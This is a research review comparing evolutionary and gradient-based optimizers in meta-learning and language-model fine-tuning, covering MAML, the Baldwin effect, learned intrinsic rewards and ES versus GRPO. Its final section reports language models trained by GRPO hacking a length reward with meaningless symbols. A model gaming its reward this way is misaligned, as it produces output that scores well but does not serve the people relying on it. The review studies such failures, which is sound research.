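Ordinary pretraining does poorly because different waves have different outputs for the same input, so the network learns something close to their average. The MAML network could predict half of a wave from points in the other half, and it kept improving for ten gradient steps although it had been trained to adapt in only one.

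In a reinforcement-learning test, a simulated two-legged cheetah earned reward for running forward in some tasks and backward in others. Its average return was −51 before learning, 293 after one gradient step and 316 after three.

Finn and colleagues also tried dropping the second derivatives from the meta-gradient. On a standard image-recognition test, accuracy fell only from 48.7% to 48.1% with one example per class, and didn't fall with five. A fairly crude estimate of the meta-gradient is apparently enough to find good starting weights, which is encouraging for evolution strategies.

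### The Baldwin effect

An evolutionary outer loop can also learn starting weights by scoring each candidate after it has trained with ordinary gradient descent. The next generation inherits only the starting weights, not the trained ones.

Biologists call this kind of interaction between learning and selection the Baldwin effect, after Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Animals that easily learn a useful skill leave more descendants, so genes that help with learning it spread. If the skill stays useful for many generations and learning it takes a lot of time or is risky, it may eventually become innate, even though no animal passes on what it learned.

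Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the Baldwin effect in 1987 with genomes of 20 genes, where only one combination of settings was useful. Some genes were fixed, correctly or incorrectly, and individuals could set the others by trial and error. Learning gave nearly correct genomes an advantage, because an individual that inherited most of the right settings could find the rest. Without learning, selection could not favor any genome until a perfect one appeared by chance.

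Under the alternative, Lamarckian inheritance, children inherit what their parents learned. MAML is Baldwinian in this sense because it discards the adapted weights. Population-based training is closer to Lamarckian because it copies learners in their current state.

### Sine waves again, with evolution

Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, compared MAML with two evolutionary outer loops on the sine-wave task, using the same network design as Finn and colleagues. The evolutionary outer loops were a genetic algorithm with a population of 100 and a natural evolution strategy with a population of 25. Unlike the evolution strategies described earlier, the natural evolution strategy also adjusts the noise scale of each weight, so it can use less noise on weights that need exact values.

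In each generation, every candidate learned the same 25 waves, taking five gradient steps on ten points from each. Its score was its average error on ten other points. Both evolutionary methods ended with errors similar to MAML's. One generation used as much data as one MAML update, but the genetic algorithm trained 100 learners on that data, while MAML trained only one. Fernando and colleagues say that MAML is more data-efficient in simple cases.

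They also compared how quickly the finished networks fitted a new wave, and again found evolution similar to MAML. But this comparison was not matched, because they took MAML's curve from its original paper, where the outer loop had trained for one inner step instead of five.

The network found by the evolution strategy already produced a sine wave before it had trained on any task. Fernando and colleagues interpret this as evolution building the structure of the tasks into the network. The shape alone is weak evidence for that, because the average of all the waves in the family is also a sine wave, with an amplitude of about 1.6, and a network that minimized its average error across tasks without learning would produce the same curve. The speed of adaptation is better evidence, because ordinary pretraining also produces roughly the average wave, but the pretrained network adapts much more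 slowly.

### Inheriting what the parent learned

Fernando and colleagues' cheetah experiments all used a genetic algorithm with 500 candidates and varied what a child inherits. They did not include a comparison with MAML. The genome contained the starting weights, the 12 movements the cheetah could choose from, and settings of the learning algorithm such as its learning rate and discount factor. Each candidate's score came from ten episodes of 30 simulated seconds.

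In the Baldwinian condition, the weights returned to their inherited values at the start of every episode. In the Lamarckian condition, learned changes carried over from one episode to the next and then to the child. A third condition, called Darwinian, had no learning.

On one task, the cheetah had to match a target speed that rose slightly with each episode. Lamarckian agents did best, followed by Baldwinian and then Darwinian ones. This is unsurprising, because the weights an agent had just learned were a good starting point for the next target. On the other task, the rewarded direction alternated between forward and backward. Here the Baldwinian agents did best and the Lamarckian agents did by far the worst. The evolved learners also had very different settings:

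| Direction task | Children inherit starting weights | Children inherit learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Discount factor | 0.92 | 0.9999 |
| Behavior | Learns to run in the rewarded direction | Runs only backward |

A discount factor sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The simulation ran at 100 steps per second, so a reward one second away is worth about 0.02% as much as an immediate one with a factor of 0.92, and 99% as much with a factor of 0.9999. Fernando and colleagues limited the factor to the range between these two values, so the gap might otherwise have been wider.

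The inheritance rule changed how heavily agents weighted later reward, which is part of their inner goal, even though the optimizer stayed the same. A Baldwinian agent has 30 seconds to discover which way to run, and running the right way is rewarded immediately, so a short horizon probably gives it a clearer learning signal. In the Lamarckian condition, each episode undid what the agent had learned in the previous one, and selection favored agents that hardly learned at all.

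The Lamarckian agents' high discount factor, 0.9999, may mean little, however. A discount factor affects behavior only through learning, and the learning rate was so low that it could hardly have mattered. The lineages that won for other reasons may have happened to carry high values.

The evidence is also limited, because the direction task had only five runs: two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one Darwinian. Even the two Baldwinian runs differed, because in one the genome could also switch off learning for individual weights.

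Some later work supports the result for learning rates. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) found that evolved learning rates rise with the distance between the environments an agent may face. Running forward and running backward are nearly opposite tasks, so the distance between them is large.

Two more recent studies conflict with Fernando and colleagues' broader conclusion that Baldwinian inheritance is better when tasks vary widely or change quickly. In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024), simulated robots in changing environments did better when they inherited what their parents had learned. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) found that Lamarckian inheritance did best in fast-changing environments, followed by Baldwinian. Timing might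 explain the disagreement. A parent's skills are useful if the environment stays the same long enough for the child to use them, but Fernando and colleagues reversed the rewarded direction every episode.

The size of such effects also depends on the control condition. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) compared simulated creatures that inherited part of what their parents had learned with creatures that received random changes of the same size. Populations that inherited learned preferences became established in all 20 runs. When the random changes were spread over every situation, at most 2 of 20 populations became established. When the changes affected only situations in which the parent had learned something, 18 of 20 did, although they took about three times as long as populations with inheritance.

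Replacing MAML with population-based training therefore changes both the optimizer and the inheritance rule, and a researcher could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

### ES-MAML

*ES-MAML* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2019) replaced MAML's meta-gradient with an evolution strategy, mainly to avoid second derivatives, which are hard to estimate when an agent acts at random. The original MAML code estimated them incorrectly, so the outer loop did not properly credit agents' actions before adaptation. ES-MAML avoids this problem because it uses only the return after adaptation.

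In reinforcement learning, however, Song and colleagues changed the inner loop too. On a new task, a policy-gradient agent plays *K* episodes with some randomness in its actions and learns which actions went well. An ES-MAML agent instead perturbs its weights differently in each of *K* episodes, then moves them toward the perturbations that earned the most reward.

The comparison of ES-MAML with policy-gradient MAML used four simulated robots, with running direction and target speed as the tasks. Most experiments used 20 episodes for adaptation, and some used as few as 5. With 5 episodes of 200 steps, the policy gradient can learn from 1,000 separate actions, while the evolution strategy has only five scores, one for each episode. Even so, ES-MAML did as well or better on the direction tasks. Policy-gradient MAML generally did better on the target speed tasks, but it was sometimes highly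 unstable with few episodes. Each method was run only three times per setting.

The methods differed most clearly in how they explored. In the four corners task, an agent on a square has to find the one rewarded corner, and it gets no reward until it is close. With 20 episodes, ES-MAML learned starting weights that sent the agent in different directions when perturbed, so some perturbed copies found the right corner and the adaptation step moved the weights toward those copies. According to Song and colleagues' summary, unmodified policy-gradient MAML didn't explore enough to find the target. A single policy would have to circle past all the corners, which is difficult to learn.

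When the reward was visible from everywhere, both methods could find a target. The policy-gradient agent made many tiny movements in several directions and compared the rewards, while the ES-MAML agent took a different path in each episode and compared each episode's total reward.

The difference in behavior is real, but the inner loop is a more likely cause than the outer one. Agents that adapt by comparing perturbed copies of themselves benefit from starting weights that make those copies behave differently from one another, whichever optimizer finds the weights. Another result from Song and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added heavy penalties for visiting the wrong corners, ES-MAML agents did much worse, and some did not explore. Changing only the inner rule, so that agents kept the best perturbation found so far, fixed the problem.

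The result also shows that an evolution strategy selects for robustness only in performance after learning. On the four corners task, ES-MAML's starting weights are very sensitive to noise before adaptation, because the agent needs that sensitivity to find the corner.

Song and colleagues could match ES-MAML and MAML more closely on sine waves, where the slope of the error is easy to compute and the inner loop could use ordinary gradient steps. ES-MAML approached MAML's error, but it needed many outer steps for such a simple problem. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) reports that ES-MAML failed on a simple synthetic problem, and argues that it may need many random samples, each requiring the inner problem to be solved again.

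In *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Distribution of Exploration Parameters Learned by Evolution Strategies*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2019) used an evolution strategy in the outer loop and gradients in the inner loop. They compared this method with MAML on Finn and colleagues' tasks, with the same amount of experience for each adaptation. Their method did better on target speeds, while MAML did better at teaching a four-legged "ant" to run in a given direction. Song and colleagues found roughly the reverse, so neither optimizer seems inherently suited to one type of task.

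Shen and colleagues also increased the number of inner steps from one to three on the cheetah's speed task. MAML then failed to learn, while their method improved. But their inner learner used a different algorithm from MAML's, with a second network that estimated the value of actions, so again the optimizer was not the only difference. They also report that their attempt at Fernando and colleagues' method failed on these robots.

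### Evolution as a way to set the starting point

Midler and Vazquez (2026) approach the same idea from neuroscience in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They describe evolution as tuning a brain's initial condition, and model it with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm scores networks after a short period of gradient learning and passes on only their starting weights. Unlike the earlier studies, Midler and Vazquez evolved each network for a single task.

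One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps. A plain genetic algorithm and plain gradient descent both learned to do it perfectly. After 2,000 generations, the networks evolved for learning kept the pole up for only about 5 steps, no better than an untrained network. Even so, they chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance would predict.

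In the other task, a network learned facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. The evolved networks' error stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Vazquez then trained networks by gradient descent, one that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148 passes through the data to reach the target accuracy, compared with 1,597 for one that hadn't evolved. Networks usually learn broad distinctions first, such as between plants and animals, and then narrower ones, such as between birds and fish. The evolved networks learned the distinctions at all levels at about the same time.

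With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes per network, evolution used about 40 million passes to save 1,449. That could be worthwhile only if many later learners reused the result, as they do in nature.

It is also unclear how much selection contributed. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise of scale 0.01, so over 4,000 generations a weight unaffected by selection would typically drift by about 0.6. Larger starting weights often make networks like this learn faster and in less distinct stages, so mutation alone might account for both findings. Midler and Vazquez didn't test a lineage that mutates without selection.

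The journal *eLife*, which published the preprint with its reviews in August 2026, called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a control to show how much selection contributed to the results. Another considered the algorithm a rediscovery of ES-MAML and noted that it was close to Fernando and colleagues' work. This reviewer also suggested that the results might depend heavily on how much learning each generation gets, since evolution allowed 100 passes and the best network needed 148.

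### Where starting weights could affect goals

In all these experiments, the task supplies the reward or error that the learner trains on, and the outer loop sets the starting weights. Researchers mostly measured the trained learner's performance on tasks of the same kind, so the comparisons are much better evidence about learning speed than about inner goals. Training can also quickly remove the effect of the starting weights, as it does in the one-weight example.

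But learning corrects only what its own training signal can detect. Suppose an agent in the maze where every door is red has two drives, one toward red things with strength *r* and one toward doors with strength *d*. Its loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(r + d - 2)^2$$

The slope is the same for both drives, so every gradient step changes them equally and the difference between them stays constant. An agent that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5) and mainly seeks red things, while one that starts at (0, 1) ends at (0.5, 1.5) and mainly seeks doors. More training of the same kind would not make the two agents' drives converge.

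The choice of outer optimizer could affect the agent's goals here. If both drives start at zero, an exact meta-gradient raises them equally and the agent has no preference. A genetic algorithm that replaces every parent selects for the right sum but lets the difference between the drives drift. With mutations of scale 0.02, the difference would typically reach about 1.4 after 2,500 generations, enough to give drives of (1.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 1.7). Different runs would produce agents with different goals but the same score and learning speed. Testing the agents with a blue door would distinguish them, but none of these studies included such a test.

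## Learned rewards, where the inner goal can be read

It can be much easier to tell what a learner will pursue from its reward function than from its starting weights, because the effect of one weight depends on thousands of others. If the outer loop tunes the rewards for a few events, such as eating or opening a door, we can look up how much the agent gains from each. We can also compare the rewards produced by two outer optimizers and work out where the resulting agents should behave differently.

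Rewards with different numbers don't always define different goals, however. On the grid with food and water, Singh and colleagues found that a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 for everything else did very poorly. Rewards that could also penalize hunger did better, although a fixed penalty for every hungry step ranks all behaviors in the same order as the first reward does. They explain that the agent's initial estimates of each action's value are close to zero, so a penalty makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it explores more. The penalty for thirst, by contrast, changes which behavior earns the most reward.

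Some numbers also have little effect on the score. The best reward function on that grid gave 1.0 for being fed while thirsty and only 0.5 for being fed without thirst. An agent is rarely fed and thirsty at the same time, so selection put little pressure on the first number, and the difference is weak evidence of a taste for thirst. A meta-gradient would probably leave such a number near its starting value, and a genetic algorithm would let it drift. We should therefore expect the numbers that matter least in training to vary most between outer optimizers. Those numbers could become important if the environment changed.

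### Why a different reward can score higher

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward for a learner *A* as

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

where *E* is a randomly drawn environment, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of the resulting life history, as before, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the outer loop may choose from. The best reward depends on the learner. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, explain that real learners have limited memory, computation and data, and a different reward can compensate for these limits. A learner without them could simply maximize the true objective.

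Suppose an agent finds one seed a day. Eating it scores 1 point, and planting it scores 3 points the next day. A learner that considers only immediate reward eats every seed if it learns from the score. If the outer loop gives it a reward of more than 1 for planting, it plants instead and scores three times as much. A far-sighted learner would plant without the extra reward. If the soil later became barren, the far-sighted learner would go back to eating seeds, but the short-sighted one would keep planting because its reward for planting would be the same.

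Every outer optimizer that solves this problem produces the same proxy, but perhaps not with the same strength, since any planting reward above 1 leads to the same score. If the agent always takes the action with the higher reward, the score jumps at 1 and is flat on either side. The meta-gradient is then zero, so an outer loop that follows it never moves from a start below 1. If the noise in an evolution strategy (ES) reaches past 1, the ES keeps raising the reward until nearly all its noisy copies plant, at about 1 + 3σ. In a genetic algorithm, any value above 1 survives and then drifts. The strength would matter if the agent came across a new food with an immediate reward of 5, because it would eat the food if its planting reward were 2 but ignore it if its planting reward were 10.

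### Other searches on the same grid

Singh and colleagues deliberately left open how to search for the optimal reward, and other researchers soon replaced their brute-force search. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, used genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are small programs instead of lists of numbers. Mutation rewrites part of a program, and recombination swaps parts between two programs. Agents learned better from the evolved rewards than from the task's own reward. Niekum and colleagues expect reward search to help most when environments vary between lifetimes, when they change within a lifetime, and when lifetimes are short.

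Dabney and Barto backpropagated through whole lifetimes on the same grid. Their method took minutes instead of hours, and its reward did almost as well as the one the brute-force search found. But a lifetime in which the agent never ate gave no gradient, so they had to add random jumps to get their search moving.

On the task with two boxes of food, total fitness was 13,833 with the gradient-trained reward and 13,374, about 3% lower, with the reward from the brute-force search. Agents with the gradient-trained reward learned quickly in some layouts and failed in others. Agents with the brute-force reward started more slowly but did better late in life, and their results varied less.

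The two papers differ on the best behavior for this task. Singh and colleagues report that running back and forth between the boxes beats staying at one. Dabney and Barto argue for staying, because an open box will probably close and refill before the agent can reach the other one. The better behavior is the one that takes fewer steps per meal, which depends on the distance between the boxes. If every move succeeds, an agent that stays gets a meal about every 12 steps. An agent that alternates gets one about every 10 steps when the boxes are 5 steps apart, and about every 17 steps when they are 15 apart. Neither behavior is best in every layout, so agents whose rewards favor different behaviors can earn similar totals.

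This is the closest that research on learned rewards has come to swapping a gradient-based outer loop for another kind, but the comparison isn't matched. Brute force is not an evolutionary method, and Singh and colleagues searched a coarse grid of values, while Dabney and Barto's rewards could vary continuously. Singh and colleagues had also chosen their reward for agents that learn by Q-learning, but Dabney and Barto's agents used a related method, SARSA. Since the optimal reward depends on the learner, the change of learning method may have put the brute-force reward at a disadvantage.

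Another of Dabney and Barto's experiments shows how a sensible-looking reward can fail. In a simple maze, they rewarded the agent at each location according to how much future fitness an ideal agent could expect from there. This did no better than a random set of penalties, apparently because the agent kept looping through well-rewarded locations near the goal instead of reaching it.

### What meta-gradients put into a reward

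Zheng, Oh and Singh brought reward learning to neural networks in 2018. Their agent learns from the sum of the task's reward and a learned bonus, while the outer loop uses a meta-gradient to tune the bonus to increase the task's reward, not counting the bonus itself. If a bonus makes an action more frequent and that action raises the task's return, the outer loop increases the bonus. The bonus improved performance on most of the Atari games and simulated robots they tried. The meta-gradient covers only the next update within a single lifetime, so the method can't easily find rewards whose benefits take many episodes to appear.

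Zheng and colleagues addressed this in their 2020 paper by scoring the whole lifetime, which lasted between 50 and 5,000 episodes. Each new agent started with random weights and learned only from the reward, which a recurrent network computed from the agent's full history. The four environments led to different rewards:

| Environment | What the agent must find out | What the learned reward encouraged |
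|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where a hidden goal is | Visiting new places until it found the goal, then returning to the goal |
| Random ABC | Whether object A or C is worth more (B is never worth anything) | Trying A and C early on, then choosing the better one, and avoiding B |
| Key-Box | Which box to open, with a key that is worth nothing itself | Fetching the key, then trying the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | Which object is better now, as A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Becoming less committed to the current best object shortly before each swap |

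The Empty Rooms reward resembles curiosity, but it stops encouraging exploration once the agent finds the goal, because there is only one goal to find. Two standard hand-designed curiosity bonuses kept drawing agents away from the goal after they had found it.

The key is a proxy like the water on the earlier grid, because fetching it helps in every lifetime. If the boxes no longer needed a key, we would expect agents to keep fetching it for a while. A reward that depends on the agent's history could adapt to such a change, but it would not have been trained to. The dependence on history also makes the reward harder to read than a table of four numbers. To find out what it encouraged, Zheng and colleagues had to feed it chosen histories and add up the rewards along the path to each object.

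The outer objective covered the whole lifetime, but backpropagation covered only five policy updates, so a second network estimated the return over the rest of the lifetime. When Zheng and colleagues scored single episodes instead of whole lifetimes, performance fell in every environment except Empty Rooms. Their result shows that a truncated meta-gradient can produce rewards that encourage behavior with delayed benefits if something else estimates the later return. The truncated gradient still misses any effect that the reward has on the agent's learning more than five updates later.

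### An evolved loss function

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, used an ES to tune a loss function, which an agent then minimized by gradient descent. The loss was a neural network that took the agent's recent observations and actions as input. At each outer step, four agents trained from scratch on each of 64 perturbed versions of the loss, and the ES ranked the versions by their agents' average final return. For the first 500 of 5,000 outer steps, the agents also learned from a standard loss, which the method gradually phased out.

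New agents learned faster from the evolved loss than from PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. On several robots they did so without any reward, since the loss could measure their progress from observations alone. The gradients of the evolved loss and the PPO loss had a rank correlation of about 0.5, so the two losses updated agents in related but clearly different directions.

The evolved loss could stop being a good proxy for hopping well when agents trained for longer than the outer loop had scored. The ES had scored agents on one hopping robot after 128 updates. When Houthooft and colleagues let new agents continue to 1,536 updates, the agents' performance declined and eventually collapsed. They fixed this by starting each inner learner from a randomly chosen agent that had trained earlier in the outer loop.

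Houthooft and colleagues also tested the loss on a four-legged "ant" that had to reach targets on its left, after outer training with targets only on its right. RL², the recurrent learner that adapts through its memory, still walked to the right, though more slowly. MAML, which learns starting weights, also walked the wrong way after one gradient step. After ten steps it did better than RL² but still learned much more slowly than agents with the evolved loss, which soon reached the targets.

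The ES may not be the reason for this result, because the comparison also changed what the outer loop tuned. RL² and MAML carry over weights that already make the agent walk to the right, while an agent trained with the evolved loss starts from random weights. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that what the outer loop tunes matters more than which optimizer it uses. Their meta-gradient reward also transferred to agents with reversed controls, while RL² and MAML did not. In both studies, a learned training signal generalized better than learned weights, although one used an ES and the other used meta-gradients.

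### Two searches over twelve numbers

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, compared two outer optimizers on a reward simple enough to read in full. The agents solve MiniGrid puzzles, moving around small rooms with keys, doors and boxes. They learn by PPO from the puzzle's own reward plus a reward for satisfying four needs: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and toggling a door or box. Each need has a weight *w*, a relief (how much one event lowers the need) and a refill rate (how fast the need grows back), for twelve numbers in total.

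Every need *h* starts an episode at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. The reward at each step is the fall in the total drive:

$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

If dropping an object has a weight of 0.966 and one drop lowers the need from 0.5 to 0, the reward for that drop is 0.966 × 0.25, or about 0.24. Further drops bring no reward until the need grows back.

One optimizer was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its noise to search further in directions that have worked. It ran for 12 generations of 10 candidates. The other was random search, which drew 120 candidates without learning from their scores. Each candidate trained three agents on each of two tasks, making 1,440 runs in all. Metoyer used another 120 runs to test each method's top three candidates with fresh random seeds, and kept the best from each method. Only the search method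 differed, so this is a matched comparison of outer optimizers, although neither uses gradients. Metoyer published the plan and the tests before the search began.

The score is the agent's average success rate over the whole of training, which Metoyer calls the area. In the final evaluation, 20 new agents learned from each reward on each task:

| Task | CMA-ES reward | Random-search reward | Task reward only | Hand-designed needs |
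|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (used in the search) | 0.837 | 0.867 | 0.286 | 0.903 |
| UnlockPickup (used in the search) | 0.349 | 0.294 | 0.003 | 0.073 |
| KeyCorridor (held out) | 0.457 | 0.298 | 0.004 | 0.768 |

The planned tests found no advantage for the CMA-ES reward over the random-search reward on either training task, though this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The CMA-ES reward was clearly better on the held-out task (p = 0.00015), but only 4 of the 20 agents trained with it mastered that task, compared with all 20 trained with the hand-designed needs from an earlier paper by Metoyer. On this task, two of those three needs responded only to picking up the key and opening the locked door, so they included knowledge that wasn't available to the searches.

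During the search, CMA-ES seemed ahead, with a best score of 0.707 against 0.610 for random search. With fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher, which reversed the order. Selecting the highest of many noisy scores could explain the drop but not the rise, and Metoyer didn't test other explanations.

Random search may have kept up because only a few choices matter. Metoyer suggests that a good reward needs positive weights on picking up and toggling, and no refill for either. A random candidate has all four properties with probability 1/16, so 120 draws should include seven or eight such candidates.

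### Reading the two rewards

The two winning rewards differ a great deal. The table shows how much an agent earns the first time each event occurs in an episode, calculated from the weights and reliefs, and how long an empty need takes to refill completely:

| Event | CMA-ES reward | Random-search reward | Refill, CMA-ES | Refill, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 | 258 steps | 117 steps |
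| Picking up | 0.16 | 0.01 | Never | Never |
| Dropping | 0.24 | −0.001 | Never | 367 steps |
| Toggling | 0.10 | 0.10 | Never | Never |

The CMA-ES reward gives an agent more for its first drop than for any other event, while the random-search reward slightly penalizes dropping things. The two rewards give almost the same amount for toggling. A new task separated these two sets of proxies, which the training tasks had not done reliably.

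The weight on dropping objects might explain why the CMA-ES reward had the higher average on UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor but the lower average on DoorKey. A MiniGrid agent can carry only one object, so on the first two tasks it must drop the key before it can pick up the target. DoorKey doesn't require this. However, among the randomly drawn candidates, those with a positive weight on dropping scored lower on average (0.105 against 0.171), and the two rewards also differ in other ways. Changing only the weight on dropping would test this explanation.

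Metoyer points out that we can't rank the methods by comparing one winner from each. A second CMA-ES run might have produced a reward that penalizes dropping, and two winners from the same method might differ as much as these two do. To attribute the difference to the optimizer, we would need many winners from each method. That seems affordable, since the original search cost about $22 in computing.

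### A shortcut the search never saw

Metoyer then gave agents a new action, absent during the search, that sets every need to zero without penalty. Using it at the start of an episode earns the agent the whole initial drive, which is 0.64 for the CMA-ES reward. Because this number is positive, Metoyer predicted before the test that learning would collapse.

Twenty new agents trained on DoorKey with the reset action, and twenty trained without it. The average success rate over training was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 agents without the reset mastered the task, compared with 4 of the 20 with it. The agents with the reset also did worse than the earlier agents trained on the task's reward alone, which averaged 0.286.

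During the search, an agent could lower its needs only by exploring and handling objects, so rewarding lower needs had the same effect as rewarding those activities. The reset lowered needs without these activities. After one reset, picking up, dropping and toggling objects earned nothing for the rest of the episode because those needs never refilled, so the agent lost most of the guidance that had made the learned reward useful.

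This loss of guidance explains the results better than overuse of the reset does. Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. Their behavior also remained close to random. Total reward from the needs was only slightly higher with the reset (0.637 per episode) than without it (0.592), so the agents lost most of their success on the task and gained very little reward.

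Only the CMA-ES reward was tested this way. By the same calculation, an immediate reset would earn 0.175 under the random-search reward. That is also positive, so Metoyer's rule would predict a collapse there too. No score from the search depended on how agents would respond to a reset, so a different outer optimizer could avoid this failure only by luck, unless the search environments included a reset.

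### The missing comparison

We found no study that tuned the same reward parameters with both meta-gradients and an evolutionary method. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) suggest comparing their own method with meta-gradients or evolution strategies, but not comparing those two with each other. Their method treats the reward function as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives, and trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop doesn't need to differentiate through the inner learner, but they expect its estimates to be noisier than meta-gradients. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, agents succeeded more often with this reward than with a detailed hand-designed one, although the reward worked much less well on unfamiliar kinds of task.

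A meta-gradient normally requires an inner learner that the outer loop can differentiate through. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) avoids this requirement by computing the meta-gradient for a simplified stand-in for the learner, so the update works with any reinforcement-learning agent.

Metoyer's twelve numbers would suit such a comparison, and their encoding suggests where the results would differ. A setting between 0 and 1 determines each refill rate, and every setting below 0.5 means no refill. Small changes below 0.5 have no effect, so the exact meta-gradient there is zero. An outer loop that started at 0.4 and used meta-gradients would never reach a setting that allows refilling, while an evolution strategy with enough noise could sample one. This could matter on KeyCorridor, where Metoyer suspects that agents used up their one reward for opening a door before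 they reached the locked door. If only evolution produced refilling needs, a researcher might mistake this effect of the encoding for evidence that selection favors persistent drives.

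## The same swap in language-model training

The most direct comparisons of an evolution strategy (ES) with a gradient method come from fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model gets further training on particular tasks. Fine-tuning has only one loop, in which the optimizer adjusts the weights that produce the answers. No inner learner changes those weights afterwards, so these studies test the effect of changing the optimizer in single-loop training, not in nested learning.

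The gradient method is usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer *i* a score *r*. GRPO then compares each score with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and *s* its standard deviation. Backpropagation raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive *A* and lowers it in answers with a negative *A*. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the others score 0, each correct answer gets an *A* of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO can also include a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model's probabilities.

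The ES in these studies standardizes its scores the same way, but compares perturbed copies of the model instead of answers from a single model.

### A reward for short answers

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) used an ES with only 30 perturbations per update to train all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With the same number of scored answers, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21 for GRPO.

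Their second experiment is more informative about goals. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on length. The reward was highest when an answer was exactly as long as a reference answer, and it fell with each character of difference. The only two training questions were the sum 3 + 5 and whether penguins can fly.

Length is a proxy here for a good, brief answer. The replies "8" and "#" are equally long, so they get the same reward for the sum, while "The answer is 8." is 15 characters too long. Reward hacking is easy to spot here because anyone who reads the replies can tell a brief answer from a stray symbol.

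With a β of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Larger penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues saw no such hacking from the ES, which had no penalty and reached similar rewards. The table shows averages over four runs, tested on eight new questions:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
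| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

KL divergence measures how far a model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's, and 0 means no change. The averages leave out models that hacked the reward, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that didn't hack it.

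Qiu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that a hack rarely has other good solutions around it, and an ES scores a whole neighborhood of models, so it again favors broad peaks. The second is that GRPO chooses each token at random, which gives it many chances to print a symbol that happens to earn full reward, and it then makes that symbol more likely. Each copy in their ES always gives its most likely answer, so such a symbol can appear only if a perturbation makes it the most likely answer. If the second explanation is right, the difference comes from where each method adds randomness and has little to do with gradients.

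The evidence is also thin. The eight runs across the two ES settings in the table showed no hacking, which is compatible with a true hacking rate of up to about 30%. The original model already tended to answer correctly, so ES may have just preserved that tendency. Still, a real answer and a meaningless one scored the same under both optimizers, and only GRPO sometimes ended up with the meaningless one.

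### Similar accuracy, more forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the two methods on Countdown and three sets of math problems, using two small models. GRPO did better in seven of the eight cases, usually by 3 or 4 points. Both of their models also appear in Qiu and colleagues' study, so we can compare the Countdown accuracies directly:

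| Model | Qiu: GRPO (best) | Qiu: ES | Abdi: GRPO | Abdi: ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 37.3% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5% | 16.8% | 37.6% | 15.2% |

On the Llama model, the two studies reported nearly the same accuracy for ES, but their results for GRPO differ by 23 points. On the Qwen model, Abdi and colleagues reported higher accuracy than Qiu and colleagues for both methods, by 42 points for GRPO and 16 for ES. The large advantage Qiu and colleagues found for ES is therefore probably due largely to how well each team got GRPO to work. Abdi and colleagues also reported the best accuracy reached during training, while Qiu and colleagues reported accuracy at the end. Cognizant's *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), a later update from Qiu's laboratory, describes ES more modestly as competitive with GRPO on math problems.

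Abdi and colleagues also found that ES harmed an ability outside the training task. They trained the Qwen model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations are likely to continue. The model trained with ES nearly reached its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 updates. With further training, its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its peak, while that of the model trained with GRPO remained stable.

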